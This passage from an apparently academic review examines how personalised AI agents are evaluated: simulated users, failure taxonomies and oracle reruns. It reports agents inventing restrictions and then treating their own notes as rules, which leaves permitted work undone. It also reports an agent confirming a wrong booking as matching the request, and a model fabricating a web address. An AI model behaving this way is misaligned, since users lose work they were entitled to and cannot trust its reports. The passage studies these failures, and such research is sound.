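An agent that can ask the user for a value may still get it wrong, either by guessing or by failing to apply the answer. For example, it may ask for the number of guests, be told "four" and still book for two. Evaluators can distinguish this error from a guess only if the trajectory shows both the question and the reply.

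### Errors that come with realism

Each extra action gives an agent another chance to fail for reasons unrelated to the user. Runs in *iPrefBench* average between 20 and 26 actions. An agent that had a 99% chance of getting each action right, and could not recover from mistakes, would complete a 22-action run about 80% of the time.

Chen and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked the agent to send a case of their favourite cola to their workplace. The agent found the right cola, then tapped the quantity button 24 times because a case contains 24 drinks, and ran out of steps before it could pay. It had correctly identified the user's preference, but a check of the final state would show only that there was no order.

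Scoring actions and personal details separately, as iPrefBench does, only partly solves this problem. An agent that never reaches the booking screen cannot enter the time or the number of guests, so it can lose points for personal details as well as for the action.

The simulated user is another source of error. The agent may be blamed for a wrong call if the simulated user withholds or misstates a preference, and it gets undeserved credit if the simulated user reveals a preference that the agent did not ask about. iPrefBench reports a check of all 89 exchanges between the simulated user and four of the agents, which found no fault in 86. In two of the others, the agent asked an unnecessary question for which the simulated user had no prepared answer, and the simulated user made up a reply that the profile did not support. In the third, the agent asked for the date, the restaurant and the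 number of guests, and the simulated user also gave the time.

How much a simulated user reveals depends partly on its instructions. In iPrefBench, the simulated user must answer only what the agent asks. The published prompt for KnowU-Bench forbids inventing facts that conflict with the profile but allows the user to volunteer extra information, so a vague question might lead it to reveal several preferences at once. HiL-Bench uses stored answers, which leave much less room for such errors. They are also less realistic, since few colleagues would respond to a poorly worded question only by saying it is irrelevant.

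These faults can be far more common when the simulated user has a difficult personality. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark whose simulated customers are impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent. In 244 of them (28.0%), the simulated customer made an error serious enough to undermine the task. Most often, it dropped or contradicted a requirement. For example, a customer meant to exchange two items insists that there is only one, and an agent that exchanges one item as asked fails the test.

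### Varying the user while keeping the task solvable

Xie and colleagues developed TIPER, a method that searches for difficult simulated users without making the task impossible. It changes only the user's manner and keeps the goal and all the facts the same. For example, one user may reveal requests one at a time, and another may give very short answers. The correct outcome is the same for every user, so TIPER tests whether the agent's results are invariant to the user's manner.

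The search starts with the benchmark's ordinary simulated user. A language model reads some of the agent's conversations, looks for a weakness and rewrites the description of the user's behaviour to exploit it. An automatic filter rejects descriptions that are unclear, tied to a single task or too similar to earlier ones. The new user must lower the agent's score on a small set of tasks. It must also pass a check on a second set, where its serious errors may affect no more than 5% of the failed runs. After up to 15 rounds, the researchers choose the user that lowers scores most and test the agent on tasks not used in the search.

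In the final test, two language models read every conversation, and the researchers discard a run if either finds a serious error by the simulated user. The agent's score on task i with user p is its average success over the remaining runs:

J_i(p) = E[V_i | I_i = 1]

V_i is the agent's success, and I_i is 1 if the simulated user kept to the goal and the facts. The effect of the difficult user p is J_i(p₀) − J_i(p), where p₀ is the ordinary user.

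GPT-5.4's score fell in all 12 groups of tasks, by between 5.8 and 33.7 percentage points. For banking, retail and airline tasks, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so those three drops could be due to chance. In one retail conversation, the customer asked separately to change the laptop in an order and the delivery address. The agent wrongly decided that the shop's rules allowed only one of the changes, although it had made both with the ordinary user.

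To check the filter, two people independently reviewed 150 failed runs that it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. After a third person settled disagreements, they judged the task still valid in 148 runs and found a specific error by the agent in 143. This strongly supports attributing the accepted failures to the agent. The audit does not show how many sound runs the filter rejected, because the reviewers saw only failures it had accepted.

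A few of the accepted failures are debatable. In one coding task, the agent asked which temperature units to use, whether the user had specific cut-offs for words like "cold", and what form the answer should take. The user replied that the units were not specified and that a simple phrase would do, but the user's hidden instructions did contain cut-offs. The agent chose its own cut-offs and failed. Xie and colleagues blame the agent because it could have repeated the question and received the answer. That is defensible, but the agent had asked the right question, and the reply suggested that the details did not matter. In a test of preferences, a user who behaved like this would make an agent that asked about preferences look as if it had ignored them.

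The results also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5.4 played the difficult user, the agent's score on telecom support tasks fell by 25.3 points. With the same user description, the drop was 4.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, each compared with the same model playing the ordinary user. Xie and colleagues did not measure how faithfully each model followed the description, so it is unclear whether these two models played a less difficult user or whether only GPT-5.4's way of playing the user exposes a weakness in the agent.

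## Sorting failures by reading what went wrong

Researchers usually explain an agent's failures by reading some or all of the failed runs. They compare each run with the reference call or the task's requirements and draw up a short list of error types. People or a language model then assign every failure to one or more types. Papers often use the resulting percentages to explain why agents fail, although the percentages depend heavily on the list and on the tasks.

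### Six published schemes

Five of the benchmarks described so far sort their errors in some way. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a much larger breakdown. It tests six systems as long-term personal assistants in eight simulated lives, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems that the agent has to notice and resolve before a deadline. In one problem, an insurer reports a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. Over three runs per system, 2,096 of 3,456 attempts failed. The researchers set aside 160 failures caused only by normal limits, such as a quota. A language model proposed a label for each of the other 1,936, and people checked every label against the record.

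PTBench needs no labeller, because its scorer already grades six parts of each answer separately. The PTBench row in the table below converts GPT-4-turbo's 2025 scores into shares of its failures. The row combines values from the request with values from the profile, because the separate scores for these two kinds of value count values rather than test items.

| Benchmark | Who labelled | Failures | One label each? | Share of failures |
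|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSpectrum | Not stated | 100 sampled from GPT-4o | Yes | Personal features and optional parameters 37%, profile with environment 31%, misread instruction 22%, hallucination 7%, format 3% |
| PTBench | Automatic scorer | 883 by GPT-4-turbo | No | Wrong value 80%, wrong platform 55%, wrong parameter names 28%, wrong tool 10%, unreadable format 3% |
| UserToolBench | Not stated | Number not stated, seven models | No | Sequence or dependency 82.1–96.5%, wrong tool 48.2–90.3%, user constraint 40.9–53.5%, missing tool 8.2–45.6%, implicit preference 5.0–16.6% |
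| *iPrefBench* | The researchers, by hand | All 79 by Claude Sonnet 5, all 96 by Qwen 3.8-27B | No | At least one personalisation error: 89% and 84% |
| KnowU-Bench, personalised tasks | The researchers, by hand | All 48 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Too little clarification 66.7%, preferences partly met 27.1%, app navigation 4.2%, wrong preference 2.1% |
| KnowU-Bench, proactive tasks | The researchers, by hand | All 20 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Unwarranted action 60%, missed action 20%, app navigation 15%, ignored refusal 5% |
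| OptionWorld | A language model, checked by people | 1,936 by six systems | Yes | Information gap 30.2%, choice or adjustment of action 21.3%, self-imposed restriction 18.9%, outdated or wrong state 6.4%, execution 2.0%, insufficient evidence 21.3% |

The two counts for KnowU-Bench follow from the published success rates.

The personalisation errors in *iPrefBench* fall into four types, depending on where the missing detail should have come from and whether the agent noticed it was missing.

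| | Agent never considered the detail | Agent considered it and got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user knows it | Silent default: books a trip on the dates the app had already filled in | Silent guess: takes "with friends" to mean at most four people and books too small a car for five |
| It is in the history | Missed inference: leaves the seating open, although the user usually sits at the bar in that kind of restaurant | Wrong inference: starts recording a run, although the user switched to morning bike rides a month ago |

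A run can have several of these errors. In the restaurant example, the agent also kept the app's default of two guests and took the first free table at 7:00, although the user wanted a table for three at 7:30. It then confirmed the booking and said that everything matched the request.

Agreement between labellers would show how much failure labels depend on who assigns them, but the papers on ToolSpectrum, UserToolBench, iPrefBench and KnowU-Bench give no agreement figure for these labels. ToolSpectrum does report high agreement (kappa 0.85) on which of two calls suits the user better, and iPrefBench does so (kappa 0.89) on whether a run met a given criterion. Whether a run met a criterion is usually easier to judge than why it did not.

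### How the categories and tasks shape the percentages

In the table, the share of failures attributed to personalisation ranges from 5% to 96%. The 5% is the rate of implicit-preference errors for Qwen 3.6 Plus in UserToolBench. The 96% includes every failure of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on KnowU-Bench's personalised tasks except the two in app navigation. The models differ, but much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted failures.

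In UserToolBench, an implicit-preference error is a failure to recover a preference that the user never stated. A separate label covers violations of constraints that the user stated or that the history supports. Counting both as personalisation errors raises their share of Qwen 3.6 Plus's failures from 5% to between 45% and 50%, depending on how many failures have both labels. The combined count is probably too broad, since ignoring a price limit in the request is not a failure to personalise. But counting only implicit-preference errors gives too low a figure, as Yin and colleagues explain, because a missed preference often shows up later in the run as a wrong tool, an omitted call or a violated constraint, and a labeller may record only the later error.

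KnowU-Bench has a similar problem with two of its categories. In its example of a wrong preference, the agent publishes the requested post publicly, although the user normally posts for followers only. In its example of partly met preferences, the agent removes expensive clothes from a cart, but in the wrong one of two shopping apps. Both agents carried out the main request and missed one unstated preference. If the two categories were merged, wrong preferences would account for 29% of the failures instead of 2%, and the finding that agents rarely mistake a preference would no longer hold.

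The choice of tasks also affects each category's share of errors, even if the agent behaves the same way. Chen and colleagues sorted failures on personalised and proactive tasks but not Claude Sonnet 4.6's eight failures on general tasks, where the instructions left nothing to infer. Adding those eight to the 48 failures on personalised tasks would lower the share of personalisation errors from 96% to 82%. In ToolSpectrum, calls that broke an app's policy (31% of errors) can occur only in the combined set. If the benchmark had twice as many policy cases and GPT-4o failed them at the same rate, these calls would make up about 47% of all errors (62 of 131).

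Some of the percentages also come from small samples. ToolSpectrum's are based on 100 sampled errors, so the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 47% for the 37% category and about 23% to 41% for the 31% category. The order of these two largest categories could therefore be due to chance. Yin and colleagues do not report how many failures they labelled, but the smallest counts that fit each model's five percentages are 60 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 114 for GPT-5.4. If the Qwen count is 60, its 5% category contains three failures. Both models failed exact matching on about 500 of the benchmark's 799 tasks, so the labelled failures may be only a sample.

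The sequence errors suggest the same thing. This label covers calls in the wrong order, missing dependencies and information not passed from one call to the next. It applies to 96.5% of GPT-5.4's labelled failures, but according to the accuracy scores, almost 30% of all the model's failures were on tasks that need only one tool. If the labels covered every failure, nearly nine in ten of those single-tool failures would have to involve a problem between calls. It seems more likely that the labelled failures came mostly from tasks with several tools, or that the labellers used the category very broadly.

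When a failure contains more than one error, a scheme that allows only one label per failure has to ignore some of them. In ToolSpectrum's example of a format error, the user asks for cosmetic primer, and GPT-4o answers in an ordinary sentence instead of the required format. The sentence names the right app and search term but leaves out the high price range and the sorting by quality in the reference call. With the format corrected, the same answer would belong in the largest category, personal features and optional parameters. UserToolBench avoids this problem by allowing several labels, and its failures average 2.3 to 2.5 labels each. Its percentages therefore can't be compared with ToolSpectrum's, where the categories add up to 100%.

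Including a category for unclear cases also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues found insufficient evidence for a specific problem in 21.3% of the failures in OptionWorld. The share was 38.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest success rate. Information gaps make up 46.9% of that model's failures, but 77% of those with a specific label. Schemes without a category for unclear cases force each one into a specific category, which makes their explanations look more complete than they are.

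Comparisons within one scheme are more informative about the agents, because the tasks and categories are the same. In OptionWorld, Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.8-Max had nearly the same success rate (36.1% and 35.8%). Information gaps accounted for 46.3% of Fable's labelled failures and 24.9% of Qwen's, while self-imposed restrictions accounted for 23.4% and 29.8%. Grok 4.6 differed more clearly, with 47.7% of its failures in choosing or adjusting an action. Unless the labellers treated the systems differently, these figures reflect differences in the agents' recorded behaviour. In iPrefBench, the two agents had similar distributions of error types, which the researchers take as a sign that the behaviour is common among agents trained to work on their own.

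### The toner order

In ToolSpectrum's toner order, GPT-4o sent an unemployed man to Tmall, an expensive shop, and sorted by quality instead of price. At least six explanations fit this failure, so a label can reveal little about why it happened.

| Possible cause | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the man's income | Personalisation |
| It noticed the income but reasoned that better toner would last longer | Personalisation, or a reasonable difference of opinion |
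| It followed another line of the profile, such as a habit of shopping at Tmall | Personalisation, or a fault in the reference call |
| It took the man's request to pay by American Express as a sign that he could afford more | Personalisation |
| It did not know which shop was cheaper | Capability |
| It did not understand the sorting parameter | Capability |

The third explanation is possible because the published example shows only part of the profile. The rest may include app habits, which the designers generated from keywords such as Tmall. The full profile might make the agent's choice look careless or sensible.

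Cheng and colleagues gave the order a label that covers both personalisation and capability errors, so it cannot help to separate them. Their description of the category, that the model tends to leave out optional parameters, doesn't quite fit the example either, because GPT-4o included the sorting parameter but gave it the wrong value, and also chose the wrong app.

### The invented web address

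In UserToolBench's article request, the owner of the home-decor business wanted details of a report about a competitor, GreenLeaf, on the Chinese news site 36Kr. The owner said the system should be able to match the web address, but the GPT model made up an address instead of searching for it.

Yin and colleagues count this as a personalisation failure because the owner had repeatedly distinguished independent coverage from paid articles and asked for concrete evidence, and an assistant that understood those preferences would not have guessed.

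The invented address suggests, however, that the model had understood the earlier conversation well enough to work out which article the owner meant, which was the part of the task that depended on the history. The address contains the names of the news site and the competitor, the words "rising star" from the headline, and the year. The model lacked the real address, which contains only a number and which nobody could have guessed.

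Plain fabrication explains the call at least as well, since a model that tends to fill every required parameter with something plausible would have produced the same address for a user who did not care about evidence. The model may also have inferred from the owner's remark that the look-up tool would accept an approximate address, or it may have missed that the search tool returns addresses.

How researchers would classify the call depends on the benchmark. ToolSpectrum's definition of hallucination includes invented values, so the call would count as a hallucination, which is an ordinary error. In OptionWorld, it might be an information gap, because the agent did not obtain a fact it needed. In UserToolBench, it fits "missing tool" because the agent skipped the search, "sequence or dependency" because no address passed from one call to the next, and arguably "implicit preference", so the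 same mistake could count towards the percentages for all three categories.

### Why a label describes a symptom

Both cases illustrate a general problem. A labeller sees the call and has to work backwards to its cause, but several causes can lead to the same call. How much the call reveals depends on how much more likely it is under one cause than under another. For two possible causes, A and B, and an observed call c,

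P(A | c) / P(B | c) = [P(c | A) / P(c | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The middle fraction is the evidence from the call, and the last is the odds of the two causes before anyone has seen the call.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent that overlooks the man's income chooses Tmall and sorts by quality 60% of the time, and an agent that thinks better toner will last longer does so 80% of the time. If the two causes seemed equally likely at first, seeing this tool call changes the odds of the first cause against the second only from 1:1 to 3:4. A labeller who picks one of them is mostly expressing what they already believed about language models.

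High agreement between labellers shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories correspond to causes. Two people who both assume that agents tend to overlook details in long profiles will give the same label, and both may be wrong.

One cause can also produce different kinds of failure. An agent that has not noticed a user's dislike of flying might book a flight, compare only flights, or skip the search for trains. These would count as a wrong value, a violated constraint and a missing tool, respectively. Yin and colleagues make this point about their own results and advise against reading the labels as "mutually exclusive causal categories". Their percentages are useful as a description of what went wrong in the runs.

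The same caution applies to OptionWorld's largest category, information gaps. An information gap can mean that the agent never retrieved a fact, retrieved it but did not combine it with others, or failed to keep it for later. An agent that never retrieved the fact needs better search, and one that failed to keep it needs better memory.

### What reading failures is good for

Reading failures takes little work because it uses existing runs, so researchers don't have to build new test cases or run the agent again. For the iPrefBench breakdown, people read 175 runs, which is a few days' work for a small team. Even a rough sort can show where to look first. For example, if most of an agent's failures are unreadable answers, there is little point in studying how well it understands preferences until someone has fixed the format.

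Reading the runs can also uncover problems that no one thought to score. In one OptionWorld run, an office rejected Qwen's request for a rent review because the evidence did not match the required procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to try again once it arrived. Five days later it was still waiting, although the office had never asked for one. A score would show only that the rent problem remained unresolved. Zhang and colleagues read the runs and found that agents often invent restrictions of this kind and then treat their own notes as rules.

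*iPrefBench* reports a similar finding about unavailable products. In one task, a user asks for the ribeye steak from their last Costco order, but the shop no longer has it. The user would accept a New York strip steak from another familiar shop, but the agent tries ten different searches for the ribeye instead of asking. In other tasks, agents buy a substitute without asking or leave the item out. All three responses fail the task, but they would annoy a user in different ways.

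People who read only failures will miss mistakes in runs that succeed. Zhang and colleagues searched the records of five of their systems for agents that repeated an operation after completing it. They found 69 cases, and in 40 of them the agent still solved the problem. Similarly, when an agent in a personalisation test guesses a preference correctly, the guess goes unnoticed because the run passes and no one reads it.

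An agent's written reasoning can narrow down the causes. In the toner example, suppose the agent had written that the man needed toner that would last. If 2% of agents that overlooked his income would write this, compared with 40% of those that cared about durability, the odds that the agent overlooked his income rather than cared about durability would fall from 3:4 to 3:80. In a real case, the workout example from iPrefBench, the agent wrote that the user's history showed frequent morning runs, so it had clearly consulted the history and relied on an old habit. We can't tell from this remark why it passed over the recent bike rides. It may have missed them or given more weight to the larger number of runs.

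Qwen 3.8-27B's reasoning often considered whether to ask the user, then justified a guess instead. An agent like this already notices when a detail is missing, but it needs to get better at judging when a guess is good enough.

Omissions from an agent's reasoning are weaker evidence. In iPrefBench, a silent default means that the agent never treated the detail as an open question, and labellers judge this partly from what it wrote. But the agent was instructed to keep its explanations concise, so one that considered the travel dates and decided to accept the app's suggestion might not have mentioned it. It would then look the same as an agent that never considered the dates. What an agent does write may also be incomplete, or may justify a choice it had already made.

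A record of the agent's input is firmer evidence because it does not depend on the agent's own account. Zhang and colleagues checked five systems to see whether the key facts were still in the agent's last input before the deadline, and found them there in 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5%). Missing key facts did not cause those failures, though the agent may have overlooked the facts it had. A benchmark with written profiles could include the same check for every preference.

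Labels can also help researchers choose which experiment to run next. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a false restriction could by itself stop an agent from acting. When they gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade it to contact the people involved in a problem, the model made a permitted enquiry in 5 of 60 trials. When a corrected note said it could ask questions but not make commitments, it made an enquiry in all 60. Because the researchers wrote the false note, the experiment shows that such a belief can cause inaction, but not how many of the 366 failures labelled as self-imposed restrictions it explains.

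## Locating failures by changing what the agent is given

A labeller who reads the toner order can only guess why the agent chose an expensive shop. Researchers who can rerun the agent can test a guess. They tell it that the user wants low prices, change nothing else, and see whether it now picks the cheap shop. If it does, the agent can apply the preference once it has it, and the original failure was in deriving the preference from the profile. If it still orders from Tmall, the missing preference cannot fully explain the failure. This method is attribution by rerun, and each rerun is an oracle condition, meaning that the agent is given the missing piece.

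Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on the agent's history should test the claim by rerunning the agent with that history changed. They describe changing a history by repairing an error in it, inserting one, swapping in harmless text of the same length, or attributing the same words to a different speaker. Studies of personalisation mostly use a simpler method, adding the missing information in stages.

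### First the passage, then the preference

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, study assistants that write replies rather than call tools, but their method would work for tool calls too. They hid 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users in long chat histories and tested each preference twice, in separate sessions. In the Know test, the user asks about the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the Act test, the user asks for something the preference should influence, such as a spring picnic spot, without mentioning the preference. Models without the history got less than 3% of the Know answers right, so lucky guesses are rare in that test.

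In the three versions of each preference, the user stated it outright, mentioned it in passing while asking for something else, or only implied it through behaviour. The best performer, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could report. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, acted on 16.3% when it had the whole history in its prompt. This rose to 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from each conversation and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new request.

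With Mem0, GPT-4o-mini could report the preference in about 1,810 of the 3,000 cases and failed to act on it in 722 of them. Feng and colleagues reran those 722 failures under two oracle conditions. In one, the agent had the conversation that contains the preference. In the other, it had the preference itself, in a sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They classed each failure by the results:

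- Retrieval failure: the agent passes with the conversation, so Mem0 had presumably not found the evidence.
- Comprehension failure: the agent fails with the conversation but passes with the preference.
- Application failure: the agent fails even with the preference.

| How the user revealed the preference | Failures | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
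| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| Total | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that comprehension is the main problem, because the model often cannot extract a preference even when given the right conversation. The rows partly support this, since comprehension failures are twice as common when the user only hints at the preference.

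The top row is harder to explain that way. In those conversations the preference was the main thing the user said, so there was little to extract, yet more than a third of the failures count as comprehension failures. The agent had also passed the Know test in all 722 cases, so it could state the preference when asked. It may have understood the conversation but overlooked the allergy when planning a picnic, which it is much less likely to do when a bare sentence about the allergy is placed next to the request.

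Mem0 stores short facts, so a perfect search of its memory would return something like "has a pollen allergy", which is closer to the second oracle condition than to the first. Some of the 383 comprehension failures might therefore be retrieval failures for Mem0, because it had extracted the fact earlier but did not find it for the picnic request. Retrieval accounts for between 31% and 84% of the failures, depending on how many of the 383 are of this kind.

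Checking what Mem0 retrieved in the failed runs would narrow this range. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents fill in tool parameters from memory, distinguishes between evidence missing from the retrieved text and evidence that was there but unused. *MemTrace* (2026) combines such a check with an oracle condition. It found that a standard search program could reach the right conversation in 93% of 300 cases, although the memory systems it tested had often answered wrongly. That program was a stand-in for the systems' own search, so the figure shows only what they could have found.

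*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) separates two kinds of retrieval failure. It gives the model either the right turns of the raw conversation or the right entries from a memory system. If the model does worse with the entries, the system lost information when it built the memory. If it does even worse with the system's ordinary search, the search failed to return what the memory held. The table's single retrieval category covers both failures, although they need different repairs.

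The grading may also inflate the last column. A language model compared each answer with one written without any memory, and passed the agent's answer only if it took the user's preference into account more. The agent is therefore unlikely to pass when the answer written without memory already suits the user. For example, if someone who loves quiet mornings with tea asks for a gift idea, any assistant would suggest tea. Such a case would count as an application failure whatever information the agent received.

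### From no profile to the one preference that matters

*AdaptArena* applies the same idea to agents that carry out tasks on websites. Its 480 tasks use copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. Half depend on one preference and half on two. Each of the ten invented users has twelve preferences, such as cycling or sorting products by name, and one past session on the websites reveals each of them. *AdaptArena* runs every task with different amounts of information:

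- No profile: the agent has only the request.
- Inferred preference: a search program picks two past sessions, and a small model infers the preference from their screenshots.
- Reconstructed profile: GPT-5 summarises all the user's sessions, using the recorded thoughts and actions of the model that played the user.
- Full profile: the agent has all twelve preferences in writing.
- Single preference: the agent has only what the task needs.

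The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | No profile | Inferred preference | Reconstructed profile | Full profile | Single preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.0% | 17.7% | 56.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 12.7% | 14.2% | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9% | 11.7% | 14.2% | 41.9% | 62.9% |
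| Qwen 3.5-27B | 9.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 3-VL-32B | 7.3% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 25.2% | 40.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed 84.4% of the tasks when it had to rely on inferred preferences. Giving it the full profile cut the failure rate by 52.7 percentage points, and giving it only the relevant preference cut it by another 14.6, to 17.1%. Most of its failures therefore came from not having the preference. Qwen 3-VL-32B still failed 59.2% of the tasks when given only the relevant preference, so better inference alone would not be enough to fix its performance.

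The past sessions did contain evidence of the users' preferences. Two people who read 60 of the sessions identified the preference 85.8% of the time on average, while the reconstructed profiles contained only 51.7% of the users' preferences.

The researchers gave three of the agents the sessions of a user with opposite tastes, to check that the benefit came from the right user's history and not from any history. Success fell to about the level without a profile, from 15.6% to 7.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. This test resembles the placebo that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, since the agent receives the same kind and amount of text, but it isn't neutral because opposite tastes can mislead the agent.

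The oracle results cast doubt on one of AdaptArena's conclusions. A language model read each run and judged whether the agent had followed the right preference. By the published rates, Gemini 3 Pro was judged to have followed it in 133 tasks but still failed 70 of them. AdaptArena attributes these failures to execution, such as failed clicks and endless navigation, and concludes that operating the website is a major bottleneck even when the agent has understood the user. But when the same model was given the preference in writing, it failed only 82 of all 480 tasks. At that rate it would fail about 23 of the 133. Unless those tasks were unusually hard, around two-thirds of the 70 failures would disappear if the agent knew exactly what the user wanted. An agent with a vague or partly wrong description of the user may keep navigating without finishing the task, even on a website it can operate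 well.

Scores for separate stages can mislead in a similar way. For the choice between a shopping cart and a wish list, the search program found the right session in only 5% of the tasks, but the agents followed the right preference in 63.3% of runs. Since the agents hardly ever had the preference, and a guess between two options is right half the time, this result does little to support AdaptArena's interpretation that agents use the preference well once they have it.

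### Taking away irrelevant tools

A rerun can also remove something that may be hindering the agent. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tried domain-first prompting with ToolSpectrum. The model named the domain of the request and, if the answer was correct, received only that domain's tools. For the toner order, this would leave five shopping apps with two interfaces each.

Cheng and colleagues report that this domain-first prompting improved the choice of app, interface and both kinds of parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo gained more than GPT-4o overall, which they attribute to GPT-4o being better at ignoring irrelevant material. But on requests involving both a profile and an environment, GPT-4o improved noticeably and GPT-3.5-turbo hardly at all. Their explanation is that GPT-4o could work out how the app's rules applied to the user once the irrelevant material was removed, while GPT-3.5-turbo could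 not do this even then.

The experiment changes two things at once, since the model first has to think about the domain and then sees a shorter list of tools. In Cheng and colleagues' sample of GPT-4o's errors, 22% came from misunderstanding the request, typically by choosing the wrong domain. Thinking about the domain first could prevent some of these errors even if the list stayed the same length. Two more reruns would separate the effects, one asking for the domain but keeping all the tools, and the other giving the short list from the start.

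Even if the agent does clearly better with the short list, the original failure may not have been a personalisation error. The long list may have distracted the agent from the man's income, or it may have made any order difficult. To find out which, a researcher could repeat both runs with a request that names the cheap shop. If the long list still causes failures, the problem is with tool use in general.

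*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) goes further and suggests the correct tool to the agent at every turn. Choosing the wrong tool then accounted for only 4% of failures, but the agent still failed many tasks because it called a tool when none was needed, called one at the wrong time or filled in the wrong arguments. Looking only at the wrong tool names in the original runs might have led someone to expect a much larger improvement.

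### Stating the value outright

An agent that is given the user's preference and still fails may not know how to apply it, or may be unable to make the tool call at all. To distinguish these, the researcher runs a fully specified control, in which the request itself contains the needed value, for example "Book me an economy ticket" for a traveller who likes to save money. Failing this version is by definition a capability error. If the agent passes it but failed when given only the preference, it did not infer "economy" from "likes to save money".

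*Know It, Act on It*, AdaptArena and ToolSpectrum all lack this control. The application failures in *Know It, Act on It* and the 17.1% of tasks that Gemini 3 Pro failed with the single preference could therefore be either kind of error. AdaptArena describes agents that kept checking a page after they had found the answer, which looks like a capability error. It also describes agents that took "favourite" to mean a page of past orders, which could be either kind.

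*Know It, Act on It* contains indirect evidence that a model's ability affects whether it acts on a preference. GPT-4o acted on 15.5% of the health preferences it remembered, compared with 32.1% of all preferences it remembered. Feng and colleagues suggest that health preferences require specialised knowledge, since an assistant must know which foods or places to avoid. They describe the weakness as common to all systems, but Gemini 3.1 Flash did slightly better on health preferences (61.8%) than overall (57.0%). A stronger model may know more about diabetes and pollen. Asking GPT-4o directly for a low-pollen picnic spot would show whether it can find one.

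*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fully specified control in a personalised test. Its benchmark, PraxisMemBench, covers 25 sessions for each invented user. Later requests leave out the user's preferences and the procedures the user has taught the agent. One oracle condition gives the agent exactly the memories the task needs. A second also gives it the required tools, their order and the source of each argument, such as "personal memory" or "the user's request".

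| Sessions passed | Right memories | Right memories and action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks | 83.9% | 94.1% |
| Tasks that produce a document or other file | 77.4% | 95.7% |

The plan removed nearly two-thirds of the remaining failures on tool tasks and about four-fifths on the others. Qin and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in turning memories into concrete actions once the agent has the right ones. The plan does not state the values, though, so the agent still has to get "economy" from a memory. The plan also gives help with tools that a fully specified request would not, so the gain combines better use of preferences with better planning. Each figure comes from one run of the test, and a session can pass without completing the whole task because the score covers only the parts that depend on memory.

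On other benchmarks, a larger gap remains after agents are given the preference. According to Qin and colleagues, the best result on *VitaBench 2.0* was 52.7% even when agents had the users' true preferences, and agents with perfect retrieval on *Mem2ActBench* chose the right tool 88.2% of the time but scored only 53.8 out of 100 on parameters. Without a version that states the values, these figures cannot show how much of the gap is related to the user.

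HiL-Bench supplied all the missing details, but its software and database tasks involve no user preferences. MPT scores stated and unstated values separately, but they belong to different parameters, so a correct destination is little evidence that the agent could have set the flight class had it been stated. Yoon and colleagues could add such a control to MPT by putting the omitted value in the request, since each case already has a reference value.

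The control may give the agent the exact word it needs, as "sort by price" would for the toner, so it is worth running one version with "economy" and another with "the cheapest seat". A more serious weakness is that the stated value comes from the reference call, which may be wrong about the user. In that case, an agent with good judgement will fail when given the preference and pass when told what to do, and the method will count this as an application failure. Rerunning the test therefore can't show whether the benchmark misjudged the man who wanted toner.

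### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 booking tasks under four conditions. The numbers are invented.

| What the agent has | Tasks passed | Gain | Failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full history | 40 | | |
| The relevant passage | 52 | 12 | Retrieval |
| The preference in a sentence | 70 | 18 | Comprehension |
| The needed value in the request | 85 | 15 | Application |

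The remaining 15 tasks are capability failures, because the agent fails them even when the request spells everything out. The other 45 of the 60 original failures are personalisation errors. A developer with these results would work on comprehension first, and could expect to gain at most 15 tasks by improving only the agent's basic skill with tools.

This arithmetic is reliable only to the extent that extra help never makes the agent do worse, repeating a run gives the same result, supplying a fact does nothing except inform the agent, and each failure has only one cause.

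### When help hurts

The gain of 12 from the passage could mean that the agent passed 12 new tasks and lost none, or that it passed 20 new ones and failed eight it had passed before, perhaps because the passage lacked some other detail from the history. Both give a total of 52. A study that reruns only the failures, as Feng and colleagues did, would count 20 retrieval failures and miss the eight losses.

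Extra information misled agents in AdaptArena. One agent with the full profile correctly looked for a European blue cheese but gave the wrong answer because it also applied the user's unrelated preference about sorting products. Incorrect help is even more harmful. In the study of tool suggestions, 98% of the suggestions at the decisive turns of runs that got worse were incorrect.

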